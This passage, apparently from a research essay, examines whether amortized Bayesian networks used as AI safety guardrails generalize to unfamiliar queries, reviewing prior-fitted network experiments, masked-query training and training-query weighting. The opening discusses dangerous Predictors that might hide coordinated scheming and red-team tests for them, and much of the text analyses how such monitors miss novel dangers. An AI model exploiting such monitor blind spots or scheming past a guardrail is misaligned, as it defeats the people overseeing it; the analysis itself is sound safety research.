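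The paper explicitly excludes harm from "honest but uncoordinated mistakes" that come from a lack of data or compute. The chemical-plant underestimate is a mistake of this kind. The formal definition of a dangerous Predictor does not require intent, so the inequality also applies to Predictors that are dangerous through ignorance. But the reasons for expecting R_shell to be small apply mainly to elaborate patterns of error. The coordination argument therefore suggests that hidden scheming is less likely, but it does not show that a guardrail will detect an unfamiliar danger.

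### Measurements that would settle the question

Researchers could use logs from a working guardrail to see how far λ differs from π. For each query in a sample of the logs, they would count the training queries similar enough to affect the network's answer, and they could test for that effect by retraining the network without those queries. They could then use the coverage bound to check whether the most consequential queries have enough training weight for a useful limit on their average error. A random sample would have to be large, since about three million log entries are needed for a 95 per cent chance of including even one query of a kind that makes up one in a million.

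Researchers could test this more directly with past accidents by reconstructing the question an operator might have asked just before each one and looking for similar questions in a training set built only from earlier records. They could also repeat the cyclone experiment with other disasters, removing one type from the training data and measuring how much the network underestimates it.

Designers could test for common causes by training many Predictors from different starting weights to the same loss. Suppose two unrelated harm queries each get a dangerously low answer in 1 per cent of 1,000 runs. If the errors are independent, the expected number of runs with both is 0.1, so five runs with both would be strong evidence of a shared cause. Bengio and colleagues suggest a related test, having red teams search narrow loss bands for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute a claim that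 R_shell is small, but Bengio and colleagues accept that finding none would not prove it.

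## How prior-fitted transformers behave on unfamiliar tasks

When a weather network underestimates a heat wave, nobody can calculate the exact Bayesian forecast, so it is hard to tell how much of the error comes from the network and how much from the posterior itself. This is easier to test with prior-fitted networks, because the experimenter writes the prior, can often compute the exact posterior, and can easily generate tasks that the prior excludes. A *task* is the hidden rule behind a dataset, such as a coin's bias or the slope of a line. The *context* is the set of labelled rows that the network receives with a query.

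### What the training loop covers

Müller and colleagues split each synthetic dataset at random into a context and a set of queries, then take one gradient step to raise the probability the network assigns to the queries' hidden labels. The weights stay fixed after training, so the network learns about a new dataset only from the context, much as a language model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. Researchers call this *in-context learning*.

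Müller and colleagues prove that if some setting of the weights reproduces the exact posterior predictive distribution, then the weights that minimize the training loss do so for every query and context where that distribution is defined. They compared their networks with other ways of computing the posterior only on data drawn from the prior, but they also tested the networks on real tables and images of handwritten characters. Hülskamp and colleagues report that the code released with those experiments covers only some of them and contains inconsistencies. Partly for this reason, they repeated the comparison with a stronger MCMC reference.

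Hülskamp and colleagues also work out what happens when the tasks in use differ from the prior. Let s be the share of those tasks that the prior can generate. The network's average log loss exceeds that of a predictor who knows each task by

P + s · (A + C + T) + (1 − s) · O

P measures how far the real tasks are from the closest tasks the prior allows. A is the amortization error on the training distribution, and the training objective targets only this term. C is the loss that remains even with exact Bayesian inference, because a finite context leaves the task uncertain. T is positive if users favour tasks on which the network does badly. O compares the network with the closest allowed task when the real task lies outside the prior. It can be negative, so a network may do better on an excluded task than any task in its prior would.

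### More rows than in training

TabPFN, the best-known prior-fitted network for tables, provided an early puzzle. Its designers trained the first version on tables of at most about 1,000 rows, yet its predictions kept improving on larger ones. Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, argues that there is "no reason to believe" the network follows the posterior of any prior at sizes it never met in training. He treats it instead as a fixed formula whose constants training has tuned, and splits its error on a context D of n rows into two parts:

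q(D) − p = [ q(D) − E q(D) ] + [ E q(D) − p ]

Here p is the true probability and E is the average over all the contexts the task could have produced. The first bracket is the *variance*, the part that depends on which rows the context happened to contain, and the second is the *bias*.

Nagler proves that if replacing one of n rows changes the answer by at most a constant times n^(−α), the variance part shrinks like n^(1/2−α). For the coin formula (k+1)/(n+2), replacing one toss changes the answer by at most 1/(n+2), so α is 1 and the variance part shrinks like 1/√n. Current transformers also have this property, because each row's influence fades as rows accumulate.

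The bias goes away only if the prediction relies more and more on rows close to the query. Suppose a network estimates the risk of a disease at age 60 by averaging over patients from 40 to 80. If the true risk at 60 is 10 per cent and the average over that range is 14 per cent, even a million patients will only bring the estimate closer to 14 per cent. A good method would narrow the age range as data accumulated, but the transformer architecture does not guarantee this. In Nagler's simulation, TabPFN's bias fell until the context reached about 1,000 rows and then stayed level. Making the trained model's predictions more local reduced the bias further.

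Larger contexts can also break a network outright. TabICLv2, a newer network for tables, adjusts its attention with a small subnetwork that takes the logarithm of the context length as input. Hülskamp and colleagues note that this subnetwork extrapolates linearly beyond the training lengths, which can saturate the attention and cause numerical overflow, so they capped its output. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that a network that extrapolates in this way answers "with the same fluency it shows on familiar input".

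Training on longer tables improves predictions on large datasets. Hülskamp and colleagues trained TabICLv2 networks first on tables of up to 1,024 rows, then up to 10,240 and finally up to 60,000. On real datasets with more than 10,240 training rows, the average network's log score improved by 6 per cent between the first stage and the last.

*Universal priors* proposes that a transformer given a context longer than any in training would act as if it used an *α-posterior*, which raises the likelihood to a power α before multiplying it by the prior. For the coin, the predicted probability of heads becomes (αk+1)/(αn+2). If α were 0.1, the network would treat 200 heads in 200 tosses like 20 heads in 20, and give tails a probability of 4.5 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent. It would be underconfident, whereas the straight-line network was far too confident on the same data. The networks that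 Hülskamp and colleagues compared with MCMC were also underconfident on long contexts, though these were still within the training range. The paper's theorems assume the α-posterior rule, and nobody has shown that it holds for transformers in general.

### Regression tasks outside the training region

A transformer can also depart from its training prior by being too general. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul, Chen and Ganguli varied the number of distinct regression tasks used in training. According to Hülskamp and colleagues' summary, networks trained on few tasks matched Bayes' rule for that finite list, while networks trained on more than a threshold number matched Bayes' rule for the whole family from which the list came. For example, if the list contains only lines with slopes 1 and 3, exact inference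 with that list as its prior can never predict a slope above 3, even if the data clearly point to 5, but a network that has learned the wider family can.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, studied what happens when training leaves out a whole region of tasks. Each input x was a list of ten random numbers, and its label was a weighted sum of them. The task was the vector of ten weights, w. Every w had length one, so the tasks formed the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. The researchers trained twelve transformers, each on tasks from a cap of the sphere, meaning all tasks within an angle φ of a fixed direction. The angle ranged from 15 degrees to 180 degrees, at which the cap covers the whole sphere. They then tested each transformer on narrow bands of tasks at increasing distances from the centre of the cap.

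Transformers trained on caps below about 120 degrees did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Those trained on larger caps had low error everywhere, even on tasks almost directly opposite the cap's centre. With noise added to the labels, the transition came at about 135 degrees. The transition angle was about the same for networks with 2, 3 and 10 layers, and for regression in three dimensions. Similar transitions appeared in a classification problem and in nonlinear regression.

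The exact posterior for the training prior cannot do this, because it gives no probability to tasks outside the cap. At best, it settles on the cap's closest task. If the true task is at an angle δ from the centre, the squared prediction error is then

|w − ŵ|² = 2 − 2 cos(δ − φ)

For a cap of 120 degrees and a task at 175, this error is about 0.85, only slightly below the error of 1 from always predicting zero. The transformers beat the Bayes-optimal predictor on these tasks, which Goddard and colleagues attribute to "the failure of these transformers to fit the optimal Bayesian solution". In the version without noise, the posterior is undefined after ten examples, because no task in the cap agrees with the data and Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero.

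The answers outside the cap were therefore useful, but they did not match the posterior the models were trained to approximate. More training would probably not have changed this, since all the models had converged.

The training loss helps explain why. Without noise, ordinary least squares, the standard method of fitting a line, can recover the task exactly from ten labelled examples, whether or not the task lies in the cap. Of the 50 predictions in each training sequence, 40 come after at least ten labelled examples, and on those a network that ignores the cap can have the same loss as one that enforces it. Using the cap lowers the achievable loss only on the early predictions, and a narrow cap gives much more useful information than a wide one. Networks trained on narrow caps did beat least squares on short contexts, while those trained on wide caps performed much like it.

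The result is less encouraging as a model of sparse coverage, because in ten dimensions the networks handled the remaining tasks well only once their training tasks were drawn from almost the entire task space. A 120-degree cap there covers about 94 per cent of the sphere's surface, and a 135-degree cap covers more than 99 per cent. In three dimensions, however, the 120-degree cap covers only 75 per cent, so the distance to the missing tasks seems to matter more than their share of the total.

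When Goddard and colleagues limited training to a small number of distinct tasks, networks trained on wide caps failed even on new tasks inside the cap. They also cite other researchers' experiments, in which transformers failed on test tasks at right angles to the training tasks, on inputs from a new distribution, and on new relations between inputs and labels. A network that generalizes well to one kind of change may therefore fail on another.

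### Supplying the prior with the query

An ordinary prior-fitted network has its prior built into its weights, so a user who thinks the prior is wrong has to retrain it. Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, made the prior part of the input. Their transformer receives datasets from related tasks before the target dataset. To predict tosses of a coin from an unfamiliar mint, for example, a user would first show the network tosses of other coins from that mint. In most of their experiments, the network received 20 related datasets of 50 rows each. Every training sequence used a different prior, so the network had to learn to infer the prior from the examples and apply it to the target.

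Other designs accept the prior more directly. Zhu and colleagues mention a 2025 network by Chang and colleagues that takes priors as histograms and a 2026 design by Whittle and colleagues that represents them as mixtures of Gaussians.

Zhu and colleagues compared their network with a hierarchical MCMC method, which was given the correct type of model and inferred the prior from the same related datasets. In linear regression, each training prior was a Gaussian centred between −8 and 8. Within that range, the network's predictions almost matched the exact posterior. When the centre lay outside the range and the target dataset was small, the network did better than MCMC, which could not infer a centre beyond 8. As on the sphere, the network benefited from not enforcing an incorrect limit.

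The network might have achieved this by pooling all the data, as if every coin from the mint had the same bias. To check for this in a classification problem, the researchers kept the target dataset fixed and changed the related ones. The network's predictions were much closer to MCMC with the true prior than to MCMC that pooled the data, so it was treating the related datasets as evidence about the prior.

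Another experiment made extreme tasks more common by drawing the task weights from Student's t-distributions, whose tails grow heavier as a parameter ν falls. A network trained only at log ν = 3 remained accurate down to log ν = 1. At log ν = 0 and below, where the distribution has no defined mean, networks predicted well only if their training had also included heavier tails. Hierarchical MCMC with the same restricted range of priors failed in nearly the same places, so in this case the network's limits could be predicted from those of Bayesian inference with the training prior.

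The results were much worse when the season changed. Zhu and colleagues trained networks to predict air temperature from location, elevation and time, using ERA5, a global record of past weather. Some networks received two related datasets from the same region at other times, and some received none. The table shows the log loss, where lower is better. It can be negative here because a probability density can exceed one.

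| Related datasets | Random test examples from 2019 | Late June, after training on earlier months | July to December, after the same training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.02 | −1.28 | −0.39 |
| Two | −2.33 | −2.06 | 7.13 |

When the training data covered all seasons, the related datasets improved the predictions, even on data from 2020. When it covered only the first half of the year, they improved the predictions for late June but made those for the second half much worse. The loss of 7.13 means that the network typically gave the actual temperature a density about 1,800 times lower than the network without related datasets did. Ignoring the order of the related datasets made the network more robust, but it still did better without these datasets.

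A network that takes the prior as an input does not need retraining when the prior changes, but the prior becomes part of the query. An unfamiliar prior, or one whose relation to the target has changed, can then cause errors just as other unfamiliar evidence can.

### Unusual inputs and real tables

On the sphere, the transformer did better by departing from the posterior because the posterior was wrong. Hülskamp and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which the posterior stayed correct and only the inputs became unusual. They multiplied the input features by 1.5, 2 or 3 and generated labels from the usual prior. That prior draws the labelling rule independently of the features, so the exact posterior was still the right target, and MCMC could approximate it.

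The network fell further behind MCMC as the inputs grew, at every context length from 64 rows up. With 4,096 rows, it trailed MCMC by more than MCMC trailed a predictor that knew the true rule. The gap between two networks that differed only in how often training had used each table length also widened. Unusual inputs therefore reduced accuracy even though Bayes' rule could still give a good answer.

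For tasks outside the prior, even exact inference can become worse with more data. *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual priors for tables link the features to the labelling rule, so the features alone are evidence about the rule. Suppose there are two candidate tasks and neither is correct. Task A has an error of 0.1 nats per row on the feature distribution and 0.4 on the labels, while task B has an error of 0.6 on the features and 0.1 on the labels. The totals are 0.5 and 0.7, so after n typical rows the likelihood of task A is about e^(0.2n) times that of task B. After 100 rows, the ratio is nearly 500 million to one, even though task A predicts the labels worse. Training a network more thoroughly on this prior would only make it reproduce this mistake more closely.

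Real tables can differ from the prior in all these ways at once. In July 2026, *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* still described the robustness of such networks to distribution shift as underexplored. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested TabPFN v2.5 and TabICL v2 on 14 datasets with shifts, including medical records, income data and images from new sources. The shifts' effects on accuracy ranged from catastrophic to benign.

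Hülskamp and colleagues found that random starting weights and training data influenced a network's answers more on datasets outside the prior, although separately trained networks still usually agreed. They compared eight separately trained TabICLv2 networks on 30 datasets that matched the prior's assumptions and 38 that did not, for example because they had too many columns or their test rows came from a later period. The median divergence between the networks was 0.0011 nats on the first set and 0.0043 on the second, about four times as large. The median rate at which two networks chose different labels rose from 1.0 to 2.2 per cent, though this increase was statistically less certain.

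### Whether the answers stay calibrated

Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, is a weaker property than agreement with the posterior. On familiar tasks, Hülskamp and colleagues' networks were almost perfectly calibrated on average, even though their probabilities were clearly wrong for a small share of inputs.

A network can stay well calibrated on a very different kind of data from what it was trained on. TabPFN learned only from synthetic tables, but *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) tested it on embeddings, lists of numbers that other networks compute from images and text. Across 22,820 tests, TabPFN had the best average rank on both measures of calibration, though logistic regression was slightly more accurate. TabPFN's calibration got worse when it received all the numbers in each embedding instead of a reduced set of, for example, 96. The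 network failed much worse on the seasonal temperature test, where it was both wrong and confident.

In the successful cases, the network could infer how the unfamiliar task worked from labelled examples in its context. On the sphere, each context contained dozens of these examples, and a representative setting in the embedding tests used 100 for each class. A guardrail judging an action nobody has tried has no labelled outcomes of that action in its context, so good in-context learning is only indirect evidence that it would judge well.

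The sphere experiment gives mixed support to the view that a unique optimum is enough. Broad training produced a method that worked beyond its training region, much as LawZero hopes, but the method was not posterior inference. A safety argument that assumes convergence to the posterior on all deployment queries would not cover such a network, even if its answers were useful.

The coverage argument fits these results better, because the training loss did not determine the answers outside the training distribution, and separately trained networks diverged there. However, its worst cases were not typical. Transformers often found a sensible general method, and their behaviour sometimes followed a simple rule, close to least squares on the sphere and to hierarchical Bayesian inference with heavy-tailed priors. There is still no way to predict which rule a network will follow on a new kind of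 task. *Position* (2025), which argues for wider use of prior-fitted networks, calls understanding when and why their approximations fail an open challenge.

Those who want to check each answer can cite the temperature experiment, where testing on late June favoured the settings that did worst in the following months. Ranking the networks by validation loss gave almost the reverse of their order on the later data. Held-out data from just after the training period did not reveal the failure, so a useful check would have needed data from the new season or some sign in the query that conditions had changed.

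## Whether networks can answer new combinations of evidence and question

A prior-fitted network always predicts a label from labelled rows, but a more general network may have to predict any part of a model from any other part. Each variable in a query can be evidence, a target or left out, so a model with d variables has 3^d query patterns. With ten variables there are 59,049 patterns, of which 58,025 have at least one target, and each of these can come with many different values as evidence. With 100 variables there are about 5 × 10^47 patterns, so even a trillion training examples would miss nearly all of them. The network can answer queries with the missing patterns only if what it learned from other patterns carries over.

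### Training on random patterns

*All-in-one simulation-based inference* (Gloeckler, Deistler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Simformer, a transformer that learns the joint distribution of a simulator's parameters and data. During training, a list called a *mask* marks each variable as known or unknown. For example, a coin model might have ten variables, the bias and nine tosses. The network would infer the bias from all nine tosses under one mask, and predict the last six tosses from the bias and the first three under another.

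Each time a simulated example comes up in training, the program picks a new random mask, leaves the known values intact and adds random noise to the others. The network receives every variable's identity, value and role, and learns to remove the noise from the unknown ones. To answer a query, the trained network starts with pure noise in place of the unknown variables and removes it in small steps while the known values stay fixed. Each run produces one sample from the conditional distribution. *GenSBI* (2026), which presents a software library that includes the Simformer, says the random masks let the Simformer switch between kinds of query without retraining.

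The Simformer generates and then discards values for variables that a query leaves out, instead of giving them a separate role. Ten variables therefore need only 1,023 masks.

Gloeckler and colleagues tested the Simformer on 100 randomly selected distributions from each of four simulators, using MCMC as the reference, and found it accurate on all of them. But they did not withhold these combinations of evidence and question from training, so the test shows only that one network can handle a wide variety of them.

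The Amortized Conditioning Engine (ACE) gives better evidence about new patterns. In *Amortized Probabilistic Conditioning for Optimization, Simulation and Inference*, Chang, Loka and colleagues (2024) trained it by randomly splitting parameters and data points into a context and a set of targets, and minimizing the log loss on the targets. In one test, ACE predicted a random half of the data from the other half. For a radio signal with 101 data points, there are about 2 × 10^29 ways to choose 50 of them, so the test splits almost certainly did not occur in training. ACE did about as well as the Simformer on two of three simulators and somewhat worse on the third.

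Learning to predict both data and parameters did not noticeably harm ACE's estimates of the parameters. On the radio model, ACE gave the true parameters an average log density of 3.14, compared with 1.99 for a network trained only to infer parameters. On a simple random process, the specialized network scored 1.09 and ACE scored 1.03, a difference within the variation between training runs.

These new splits were an easy test, because training had also used random splits that looked much like them. Chang and colleagues warn that ACE becomes unreliable when real data differ from the simulations.

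### Gaps in the patterns

In *OneFlowSBI*, Nautival, Ju and colleagues (2026) gave the mask a third value for absent variables, so that their network could answer all 3^d patterns directly. They tested it on blurred, noisy pictures of clothing. When they also supplied a fifth of the original picture's 784 pixels, the network's error and uncertainty both fell. There are about 10^169 ways to choose that many pixels, so training had almost certainly not included the same set. When they removed an 8-by-8 block from the blurred picture, the network's uncertainty rose in and around the block and changed little elsewhere, as it should. The Simformer's uncertainty did not change in response to the missing block.

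Nautival and colleagues prove that the best possible network under their training objective gives the correct distribution for every mask with positive training probability. In a fifth of training draws, their program creates the mask by giving each variable one of three roles at random. If the three roles were equally likely, a particular mask in their 24-variable model of predators and prey would come up by this route about once in 1.4 trillion draws. The theorem covers that mask, but a real training run would probably never include it.

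A version trained without these random patterns had the most accurate posterior and likelihood of the four training mixtures compared, but its training included no questions with partial evidence. The comparison tested only the standard queries, so it does not show how well the network would answer the questions left out of training.

Training on more patterns can also reduce accuracy on the common ones. Gloeckler and colleagues found no benefit in their small benchmarks from training the Simformer on the posterior alone. But on the much larger clothing problem, Nautival and colleagues found that its error was 0.326 when trained on all conditionals and 0.245 when trained only on the posterior. Their own network, which answered every kind of query, had an error of 0.111, so the architecture mattered more than the number of patterns.

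### Why familiar parts can answer a new question

A joint distribution over ten yes-or-no variables takes 1,023 numbers to specify. If the variables form a chain, in which each one depends directly only on the one before it, 19 numbers are enough, one for the first variable and two for each of the other nine. Those 19 numbers determine the answers to all 58,025 questions, except any whose evidence is impossible. A network that learned the few parts of such a model, and how to combine them, could answer questions that were not in its training data.

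Designers can build known structure into a network. The Simformer accepts a second mask that limits which variables exchange information in each layer. *Scalable Diffusion SBI for Compositional Inference under Simulator Misspecification* (2026) describes using this mask to encode an expert's graph of dependencies. The mask improved the Simformer's accuracy most when few variables interacted directly. But information can still pass between two variables through a third over several layers, so the mask does not guarantee that the network respects the graph.

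Which variables depend on each other can also change with the evidence. A dead battery and an empty fuel tank may be unrelated, but once a car fails to start, ruling out one makes the other more likely. A mask with directed connections has to change to reflect this. Other structures need a different design. *Conditional Diffusion Models for Amortized Bayesian System Identification* (2026) notes that the Simformer does not encode the structure of systems in which fixed parameters affect every time step.

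Without built-in structure, a network may learn each kind of answer separately and never learn the parts. Suppose a guardrail has to judge the risk of a toxic gas release at a chemical plant after a pump fails. A pump failure leads to overheating with a probability of 40 per cent. Overheating leads to a release with a probability of 20 per cent, and without overheating the probability is 0.1 per cent. If the pump affects the release only through the temperature, summing over the two possible temperatures gives

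P(release | pump fails) = 0.4 · 0.2 + 0.6 · 0.001 ≈ 0.081

Suppose that training included questions about overheating after a pump failure and about releases at each temperature, but never about releases after a pump failure. If asked directly about releases after a pump failure, the network might give 1 per cent, although its other answers imply 8 per cent. A guardrail with a 5 per cent threshold would allow the action based on the 1 per cent figure but block it based on the 8 per cent figure. The training loss scores each answer separately, so it would not penalize the contradiction. Some training methods add a penalty for such inconsistencies, and some systems average over intermediate statements when a query arrives.

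The combined answer is correct only if the assumed chain is correct. Suppose the pump also supplies the equipment that cleans escaping gas, so that overheating after a pump failure leads to a release 60 per cent of the time. The correct answer is then 0.4 · 0.6 + 0.6 · 0.001, or about 24 per cent. The network cannot learn this from training on pump failures with temperatures and, separately, on temperatures with releases. It needs examples with all three variables, or some other knowledge of how the plant works. Errors can also build up along a chain. If a disaster requires six steps and the network underestimates the probability of each by a fifth, the combined estimate is about 26 per cent of the correct value.

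ACE can contradict itself in another way, because it predicts several variables jointly by adding one predicted value at a time to the context. By the rules of probability, the order makes no difference:

P(overheats) · P(release | overheats) = P(release) · P(overheats | release)

A trained network gives the four answers here separately, so its two products may differ. Nautival and colleagues acknowledge that their network's answers may likewise not all fit one joint distribution after finite training. Bengio and colleagues accept the same limitation for the Scientist AI, writing in the Predictor paper that in practice the Predictor "will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution".

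An experiment with water waves shows that summing out missing variables can do worse than answering directly. Nautival and colleagues asked networks to infer the depth of a 1,000-kilometre channel from the first few hours of a 100-hour wave record. The Simformer generated the later hours and discarded them, while their own network treated those hours as absent. Their network was more accurate at every cut-off they compared, and the Simformer was overconfident. For the shortest record, the Simformer must generate about 19,000 values to obtain 100 depths, and errors in those values can affect the depths. The two networks also had different architectures, so the method may explain only part of the difference.

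The network's uncertainty was also consistent with the physics, staying high ahead of the wave and dropping once the wave had passed, although the network never received the wave's arrival times. This suggests that the network had learned something about how the channel works.

### Shared mechanisms and the meaning of statements

The Scientist AI relies on familiar parts in its causal models and in its language. In a causal model, each variable has a *mechanism*, a function that computes its value from its direct causes and random noise. Requirement 3.32 of the Predictor paper states that for every future variable y there must be a past variable y′ with the same mechanism:

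f_y = f_y′

Bengio and colleagues describe this as the assumption that causal laws do not change over time. Under this assumption, records of past pump failures are evidence about next year's failures, because the same function governs both. If the records leave the function uncertain, predictions about next year are uncertain too.

This requirement constrains the causal models, and therefore the posterior that the Predictor should approximate. It does not make the network reuse what it learned about the past. A network could match the posterior on questions about the past and still answer questions about the future badly, even though the same mechanism determines both answers.

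A familiar mechanism can also receive unfamiliar inputs. Twenty yes-or-no causes have about a million possible combinations, and the records may include only a few thousand of them. For a new technology, the shared mechanisms may be as basic as chemical reactions. Predicting an accident from them would take a long calculation, and an error at any step could change the result.

Bengio and colleagues cite Proposition 4.16 for the claim that the structure of language lets the Predictor understand queries that never appeared in training. The proof assumes that the Predictor approaches the posterior on each query, and the argument makes no use of the structure of language. The proposition therefore does not establish that the Predictor will generalize well, though compositional language is a reason to hope that it will.

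Safety questions may also combine a form and a subject that rarely occur together in the training data. A guardrail has to query whether a compound is toxic, whereas most training records show only that somebody said it was. The few records that state facts directly cover a narrower range of subjects. Bengio and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that the network is also trained on factual statements about the other subjects, because training requires evaluating whether each reported claim is true.

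That practice helps only if the network gives the statements their intended meaning. Bengio and colleagues expect *semantic anchoring* to ensure this. The statement that a compound is toxic can help explain laboratory measurements, hospital records and warnings in several languages. A network that gave the statement another meaning would explain part of this evidence less well, or would need a more complicated model to do so. More varied evidence makes it harder for a wrong meaning to fit.

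Anchoring is weakest when a wrong meaning fits almost all the evidence. Suppose the network interprets "the compound is toxic" as "experts would call the compound toxic". The two meanings differ only when experts are mistaken. If ten records involve such mistakes, and each is twice as likely under the intended meaning, together they favour it by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. A prior that favours short theories would still outweigh this evidence if the wrong meaning made the theory 11 bits shorter. A guardrail's accuracy matters most in the cases where experts are mistaken, since these include dangers they have missed.

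Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to be uncertain when the evidence does not settle a statement's meaning, which would make the guardrail more cautious. They assume adequate semantics, and they also assume that the best causal models will explain what people say largely through facts about the world. They accept that skill with language does not guarantee that a factual statement has the intended meaning.

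### Tests of consistency and of withheld combinations

In the Predictor paper, Bengio and colleagues recommend empirical tests of both assumptions but report no results from them. The tests include *minimal pairs*, which are queries that differ in a single respect. The table shows the conditions that correct probabilities must satisfy.

| Pair of statements | Requirement |
|---|---|
| A statement and its paraphrase or translation | The probabilities are equal |
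| A statement and its negation | The probabilities add up to one |
| "The plant will explode and kill someone" and "The plant will explode" | The second is at least as probable as the first |
| "The compound is toxic" and "The manufacturer said the compound is toxic" | The probabilities may differ in either direction |

Some of these tests reveal errors even when nobody knows the correct answer. If a network gives 60 per cent to a statement and 60 per cent to its negation, at least one answer is wrong by 10 percentage points or more. No such rule applies to the last pair, but a network that always gave the two statements similar probabilities would probably be confusing facts with reports of them. Another proposed test uses factual statements on subjects where training contained mostly claims, which comes closest to testing a new combination.

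Current language models may give mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent. The models that Lee and colleagues tested overestimated rare events, giving them 5 per cent or more on average. A model that gave 5 per cent to each of 60 mutually exclusive outcomes would assign 300 per cent in total. This evidence is indirect, because Lee and colleagues compared forecasts with what happened, and a model might correct its estimates if it saw all 60 outcomes together.

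Masked networks allow a more direct test of new combinations, because MCMC can supply the correct answers for a small model. Researchers could withhold a random tenth of the patterns from one training run. In another, they could withhold every pattern with a chosen variable as evidence and another as the query, as with the pump and the gas release. The second test is much harder, because no similar pattern would remain in training.

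If errors on the withheld patterns kept falling towards zero in both runs as training continued, that would support the view that enough compute suffices in practice, although no theorem would guarantee it. If errors on the withheld patterns stopped falling in the second run while accuracy on the trained patterns kept improving, that would support the coverage view, especially if separately trained networks converged to different answers.

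People who want to check each answer need to know whether direct and combined answers disagree most on the queries with the largest errors. If they do, a guardrail could treat disagreement as a warning. But the check would miss the error if a network gave a gas release a 1 per cent chance and overheating only a 4.5 per cent chance, because its direct and combined answers would agree.

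## Choosing which queries to train on

The training query distribution π is a design choice, because Bayes' rule determines the correct answer to each query but not how often the query should appear in training. An experimenter who withholds a combination of evidence and question from training could just as easily include it. Designers can draw queries from the prior, oversample queries they are worried about, concentrate on a single observation, or search for queries that the network gets wrong. All of these methods have drawbacks, and some change the answers the network learns unless the designers correct for the effect.

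### What reweighting changes

Suppose the designers multiply the loss on each query by a positive weight w(x, y). If d(x, y) is again the expected excess loss on a query, the total excess becomes

E over (x, y) ∼ π of [ w(x, y) · d(x, y) ]

Because the weights are positive, the weighted excess is zero exactly when the unweighted excess is zero, so weighting doesn't change the optimum on the queries that π covers. Oversampling doesn't change it either, because drawing a query ten times as often has the same effect on the expected loss as multiplying its loss by ten.

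The weighting of training queries does affect the answers of a network that cannot reach the optimum. Suppose a small network cannot distinguish routine actions, which carry a 0.1 per cent risk of harm, from a type of unusual action that carries a 5 per cent risk. It has to give both the same probability, and the log loss is lowest at their weighted average. If unusual actions make up 1 per cent of training, the network outputs 0.15 per cent for everything, and a guardrail with a 1 per cent threshold lets every action through. If they make up half, the network outputs 2.55 per cent and the guardrail blocks every action. A larger network could learn to output 0.1 and 5 per cent under either weighting. The averaging in real networks is less crude than this, but oversampling one group still tends to improve the answers there and worsen them elsewhere.

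The weight has to depend only on the query. If the designers oversample cases according to how they turned out, they change the answer that gives the lowest loss. Suppose 1 per cent of actions of some kind end in harm, and the designers, short of examples, include harmful cases ten times as often as harmless ones. The network then learns to report

10 · 0.01 ÷ (10 · 0.01 + 0.99) ≈ 0.092

or about 9 per cent. Dividing the loss on each harmful case by ten brings the answer back to 1 per cent. Statisticians call such corrections *importance weights*. Designers can add more questions about disasters without any correction, but adding more disasters requires one.

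Designers who oversample rare queries can choose whether to correct for it with importance weights. Suppose a group makes up one query in a million, and the designers draw it a thousand times as often. If they also divide its loss by 1,000, the network trains on many more examples of the group, which makes training less noisy, but the group has no more influence than before on how the network trades off errors between queries. If they don't divide the loss, the group's influence rises a thousandfold. A guardrail's designers would usually want that for questions about harm, but they could not do it for every rare group, because the groups' shares of the training weight must add up to one.

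### Prior draws, wider priors and single observations

The simplest choice is to draw parameters from the prior and simulate data from them, as in the coin network's training. One more observation simulated from the same parameters can serve as the label because, as *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference* (2026) explains, it follows the posterior predictive distribution. The drawback is that data the model rarely generates are also rare in training.

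Suppose a model has one unknown quantity θ, with a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and θ is measured with noise of the same size. Only about one simulation in 90,000 gives a measurement above 6. If the designers widen the prior to a standard deviation of 3, about one in 35 does. But the wider prior also changes the posterior. For a measurement of 3, the network would learn to return a posterior mean of 2.7, whereas the posterior mean under the original prior is 1.5.

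Importance weights can undo this change. The program multiplies the loss on each example by the ratio of the original prior density to the wider one at the simulated θ. Most of the total weight then falls on a minority of the simulations, which reduces the effective sample size. By a standard measure, the effective sample size in this example is 46 per cent of the number of simulations. With ten such parameters it is 0.04 per cent, so a million weighted simulations are equivalent to about 400 unweighted ones.

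Kühmichel and colleagues describe giving the network the prior's width as an input, an alternative that needs no weights. An analyst can then see how much the result depends on the prior, but a width unlike those used in training can cause errors, as with other networks that receive their prior with the query. They also mention training on simulated outliers, which makes a network more tolerant of corrupted data but somewhat less accurate. The network then approximates the posterior of a different model, one that includes outliers and may describe the data better.

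Sequential methods direct the simulations towards one observed dataset. After a first round of training on prior draws, the program uses the network to estimate the posterior given the real data, draws new parameters from that estimate, simulates from them and trains the network again. For example, if the data are 200 heads in 200 coin tosses, about half of the simulated sequences match the data when the coin's bias is drawn from the correct posterior, compared with one in 201 when it is drawn from a uniform prior. The program has to correct for no longer drawing parameters from the prior. Otherwise the evidence will be counted twice, and the network will put the probability of tails on the next toss at 1/402 instead of 1/202.

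The resulting network is accurate near one observation, so an analyst with another dataset has to repeat the process. This approach can be worthwhile for a scientist with a single expensive measurement and a slow simulator. It would not suit a guardrail, which needs an answer to each new query within seconds. Sequential methods also cannot help when no parameter setting makes the simulator produce data like the observation.

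### Searching for the network's errors

Designers who do not know which queries are hard could have the training program find them. Training more on queries with a high log loss can favour queries the network already answers correctly, because the loss includes unavoidable uncertainty as well as error. A network that correctly gives a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of heads has an expected loss of 0.69 nats. A network that reports a 0.1 per cent risk when the correct figure is 5 per cent has an expected loss of only 0.35 nats.

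The loss of a GFlowNet does not have this problem, because it is zero wherever the network is right. For a candidate h with weight w(h), built by a sequence of steps τ, the loss is the square of

δ(τ) = log [ w(h) · P_B(τ | h) ] − log [ Z · P_F(τ) ]

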